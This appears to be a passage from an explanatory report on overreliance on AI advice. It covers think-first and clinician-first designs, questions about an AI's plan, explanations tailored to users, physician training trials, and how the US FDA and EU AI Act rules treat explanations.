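In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice by withholding some information or by making people commit to a judgement before they saw the AI's recommendation. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), in one-off decisions this reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. Ghosh and colleagues note that users often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has little reason to adopt these designs.

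Later experiments have not always repeated the success. *AI Watchdog* describes one in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who arguably most need an interruption. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a study of designs that had people read, highlight or form their own view first, and reports that forcing can make the bias worse. It also warns of "alert fatigue" among physicians, who may start to dismiss interruptions if they see too many.

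A milder design shows the explanation only when the user asks for it. But people have to feel some doubt before they ask, and most participants in the experiment on sources never opened a link. Another design gives part of a solution and leaves the user to work out the rest. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which partial explanations reduced overreliance and sometimes helped people learn. In a study that *AI Watchdog* cites, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. This may be because the part left out would have revealed the error.

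### A first answer as a warning signal

A user who commits to an answer can compare it with the AI's. How much they learn from a disagreement depends on how often they are right. Suppose each question has two options, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the user's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The table shows the results over 100 questions.

| User's accuracy without AI | Disagreements | Disagreements in which the AI is wrong |
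|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| 70% | 38 | 14 (37%) |
| 90% | 26 | 18 (69%) |

When a user who is only guessing disagrees with the AI, the chance that the AI is wrong is still 20%, so the user learns nothing from the disagreement. A user who is right 70% of the time has good reason to check further, but would usually be wrong to insist on their own answer. Only the most accurate user should normally keep their own answer. Committing to an answer first is therefore most useful to people who know the subject, and is useful to others only if they have a way to check.

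People also make some of the same mistakes as the AI, and a shared mistake produces no disagreement. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians interviewed simulated patients by voice. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could not see it still gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time.

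### Clinician first or AI first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians each work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group gave their own first, using ordinary reference sources, and could revise it after seeing the AI's. In both groups, the system then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, with evidence for and against each diagnosis.

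| | Clinician first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |
| Physicians who enjoyed working with the system | 98% | 96% |
| Cases in which the AI's analysis contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses | 48% | 3% |

Physicians in the clinician-first group scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, so both orders led to higher scores than ordinary sources did. The difference in final scores between the orders could easily be due to chance. The difference in time could be too, although it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Almost everyone liked the system, so having users commit to an answer first need not be unpopular if they get something useful afterwards.

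Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for a patient. The AI alone averaged 87%, so moving towards its answer usually helped. Because the researchers planted no errors, the trial shows that committing to an answer first does little or no harm with a good AI, but not how well it protects physicians when the AI is wrong. In the skin experiment, people did worse on the cases the AI misdiagnosed when they had seen its answer first.

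The last row of the table shows a problem with having the clinician go first. When the physicians pasted their own diagnoses into the system, the AI's supposedly independent analysis repeated all of them in 14 of the 29 cases examined, compared with one of 29 when the AI went first. A physician with a wrong diagnosis may therefore see it repeated in what looks like an independent second opinion. A developer could avoid this by having the model complete its analysis before it receives the clinician's diagnoses.

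### Questions about the AI's plan

Many AI tools now write a plan before they carry out a longer task, and the user is supposed to check it. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan help users do this. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o, and planted errors in three of the tasks. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, and a third did both. A fourth group saw no questions.

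People who had answered the questions about assumptions missed the planted errors least often, and people who had answered the what-if questions missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was the only significant difference in overreliance. Neither group differed clearly from people who saw no questions, so the paper's conclusion that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than this comparison supports.

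A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, appears to contradict the conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumption questions more than halved the odds of accurate feedback. But this analysis exactly reverses the original order of the four groups. It also makes people look more accurate on the flawed drafts, while the unadjusted results show they were less accurate. The simplest explanation is that the statistical model estimated the odds of inaccurate feedback and the researchers read them as the odds of accurate feedback. If so, the analysis supports the assumption questions. It also shows that open-minded people judged the drafts better, although the paper reports the opposite.

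The questions did not noticeably increase participants' reported mental effort. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, but overreliance was highest with these questions. A company that chose between the two designs by surveying its users would probably pick the one with more overreliance.

### Fitting the explanation to the reader

A question about hidden assumptions suits readers who know enough to recognise one. Others may need something different, and several researchers want systems to adapt. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose "User-Sensible AI", which developers would design for particular communities, with experts helping to connect each community to the system. They would also have qualified experts verify a system's outputs, rather than rely on explanations to earn trust. This is a position paper, and it does not test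 these proposals.

For the public, Xu wants health systems that can tell a user, "You should not rely heavily on this answer". In the interview with Columbia DBMI, Xu also suggests that a chatbot should help patients prepare for an appointment by listing what they noticed, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. A patient who arrives with questions about a mole is easier to help than one convinced it is melanoma. The suggestion does little for people who cannot get an appointment.

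For students, the usual proposal is for the AI to ask guiding questions before giving the answer. Ghosh and colleagues describe research by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which beginners had to explain their reasoning step by step before an AI gave them code. This kept them engaged and prevented passive copying.

The proposal for clinicians is to show a short list of reasons, including the evidence against each diagnosis. Cusacovich and colleagues tested a fairly similar system, which displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons during the consultation, along with questions to ask and examinations to perform. Physicians included a correct diagnosis among their final three 74.6% of the time with the system and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer, and the physicians rated the system highly.

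The brief reasons did not clearly keep physicians from over-relying on the system. When its leading suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the physicians' first diagnoses matched it, compared with 38.8% when they could not see it. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = .09). The system's maker also took part in the study.

| Reader | Proposed version | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Plain answer, clear limits and questions for a doctor | Separate tests of hedges and disclaimers, but not of the whole proposal |
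| Students | Guiding questions before the answer | Socratic tutoring, and coding exercises that require reasoning first |
| Clinicians | Brief reasons, with evidence for and against | Everett and colleagues, and Cusacovich and colleagues |

None of these trials compared an explanation fitted to readers' knowledge with a good general one given to a similar group. They therefore support some of the formats but do not yet show that different readers need different ones. A format that suits clinicians in one study also may not suit them in another. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, explanations made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or encouraged overreliance, so a few studies must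 have found both.

### How a system could tell readers apart

To choose a version of an explanation automatically, a system has to estimate what the user knows. It could ask users how much they know, but people judge their own knowledge poorly. It could ask for their job title, but that helps only with questions about the job. A few test questions on the topic would be more reliable, though many people would resent having to answer them first.

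To estimate how readily users defer to it, a system needs a record of their behaviour. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, a measure of how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. The system can calculate it only if users commit to an answer first, so a think-first design would also supply the data for tailoring. But a high switch fraction is not necessarily a problem, because a sensible novice will often switch to a good AI's answer. Identifying people who defer too readily requires data on what they do when the AI's advice is wrong, and in ordinary use the system has no record of which advice was wrong.

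One solution is a set of practice questions with deliberately wrong advice. An invented example shows how many would be necessary. Suppose 20% of users are deferential and accept wrong advice 80% of the time, while the others accept it 30% of the time. A user accepts two wrong answers out of two. The chance that this user is deferential is

(0.2 × 0.8²) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.3²) = 64%

More than a third of the people the system labelled deferential would be mislabelled. If it applied the label only to people who accepted four wrong answers out of four, about 93% of the labels would be correct. But few people would sit through that many trick questions, and it would be wrong to plant false advice among real questions about someone's health.

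Overreliance may be detectable from how people work with a chatbot. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks for such signs and cites earlier research on adjusting AI help to each person's rate of overreliance.

### Objections to tailoring

Misclassifying users can do harm in both directions. A patient with a long-standing illness may use medical terms so fluently that a system takes them for a clinician and leaves out the plain warning. A nurse who writes informally may get the simplified version and miss a detail that would have revealed an error. Letting users choose their own version avoids the guesswork, although some will choose the expert version because they overestimate their knowledge.

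Privacy is a harder problem, because a useful profile would record which subjects a person is ignorant about and how easily they give in. A scammer would pay for that information, and an advertiser might too. The system could delete the profile after each conversation, but it would then have to build a new one each time.

People may also find tailoring condescending. Withholding reasons from users who seem easily led treats adults as unable to handle them, usually without telling them. The benefit would have to be large to justify this, and it looked tiny in the study of Chinese medical students. Giving everyone the reasons and adding a warning or a question for some users is easier to defend.

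The most relevant objection to tailoring is that it may make misleading explanations more convincing. An explanation that uses the reader's vocabulary and examples from their life is easier to follow, whether the answer is right or wrong. If people mistake ease of understanding for a reason to believe, as some researchers think, a tailored explanation of a wrong answer will do more harm than an untailored one. This is still a hypothesis, but an experiment could test it by comparing how often people accept wrong answers with tailored and untailored explanations.

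An operator who wanted to mislead users could use the same profile to find the argument most likely to work on each one. Think-first designs might help, but *AI Watchdog* knows of no evaluation of them against manipulative design in longer conversations.

### Training users

Training requires no profile, and it prepares people for every system they will use. The most direct evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors deliberately inserted. Those given the flawed suggestions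 scored significantly lower.

Twenty hours of training did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. The trial cannot show whether the training made them less vulnerable, because it had no untrained group. Some physicians may have scored lower because they followed a wrong suggestion, and others because they rejected it but lacked the good advice their colleagues received. A third group with no AI would have separated these two causes.

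A reminder at the moment of decision may add to what training achieves. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a reminder with 72 physicians who had received AI training. Three of the six cases came with a seriously wrong recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The reminder combined a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test with an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a red, amber or green light. The ratings were based on the average judgement of three other language models.

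Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The rating came from several models, so it did not depend on the explaining model's rating of its own answer, but it would fail if all the models made the same mistake. The trial does not show which cue helped, or how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice rather than accepting right advice. Because half of the cases contained errors, the trial also rewarded caution more than ordinary practice would.

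Training would also have to help people notice when AI has misled them, which seems hard. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 early-stage medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

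Training may still be worthwhile for other reasons, because getting good answers from an AI system seems to be a different skill from catching its bad ones. Strong and colleagues found that the benefits of working with AI depended partly on training, and Cusacovich and colleagues cite recent evidence that physicians gain more from AI when they have had structured training or work with it collaboratively.

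### US rules for clinical software

US law already treats clinicians and patients differently. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) set out the four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

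Software that makes recommendations to patients cannot qualify, because no professional reviews the recommendation before the patient decides. CITI Program calls such software "generally device territory". A tool that diagnoses moles from photographs fails the criterion on images, even if only doctors use it. All four criteria concern what the software is for, so whether a general chatbot qualifies depends a good deal on how its maker describes it.

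On 6 January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria with a version that is more permissive in places. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the wording under which software for urgent decisions automatically lost the exemption. Instead, the agency will consider urgency and the degree of automation when it decides whether a professional can really review the basis for a recommendation. It makes sense to consider them there, since the pathologists who worked under time pressure made larger errors when the AI misled them.

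To support such a review, the software should also present relevant facts about the patient and other "knowns" and unknowns, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) keeps the agency's existing policies on device software for patients and caregivers.

### EU rules and their dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for the organisation that uses a system, the people who oversee it and the people its decisions affect. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring and in medical devices. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a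 machine too readily. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the AI's role in it.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the current dates.

| Rule | Applies from |
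|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since July 2026 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Companies must now "take measures to support" AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This duty covers staff and others who operate a system on a company's behalf, so a member of the public who asks a chatbot about a rash gets no training under it.

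The EU AI Act's right to an explanation may have little practical force for now. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the organisation using the system owes the explanation, even if a human took part in the decision, and that it relies on the provider for the necessary information. But the provider's duty to supply that information under Article 13 does not begin until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a bank could therefore owe no explanation for decisions it makes with an older system.

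### Whether a fluent self-explanation would be enough

Whether a language model's explanation qualifies under the US exemption depends largely on what "basis" means. If it means the medical grounds for a recommendation, the explanation could qualify, provided it also includes the evidence against the recommendation. If it means what actually led the software to its recommendation, a plausible explanation is not enough, because it may leave out the real cause.

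The problem is sharper under Article 86, because it concerns the AI's part in a decision. If a bank passes on a language model's own explanation for refusing a loan, the applicant may receive a reason that is clear and polite but false. The bank would do better to rerun the model with a different income, then with a different postcode, and base its explanation on which change alters the decision.

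Article 14 suggests a different test, based on how explanations affect overseers' decisions. An explanation that makes overseers accept more wrong answers works against the article's purpose, even if every sentence in it is accurate, and the trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness alone will not offset this effect. A provider could measure it by counting how many wrong recommendations the intended users correct with and without explanations. Strong and colleagues note that the FDA's transparency principles for medical devices based on machine learning already include the performance of "the human-AI team", which this test would measure.
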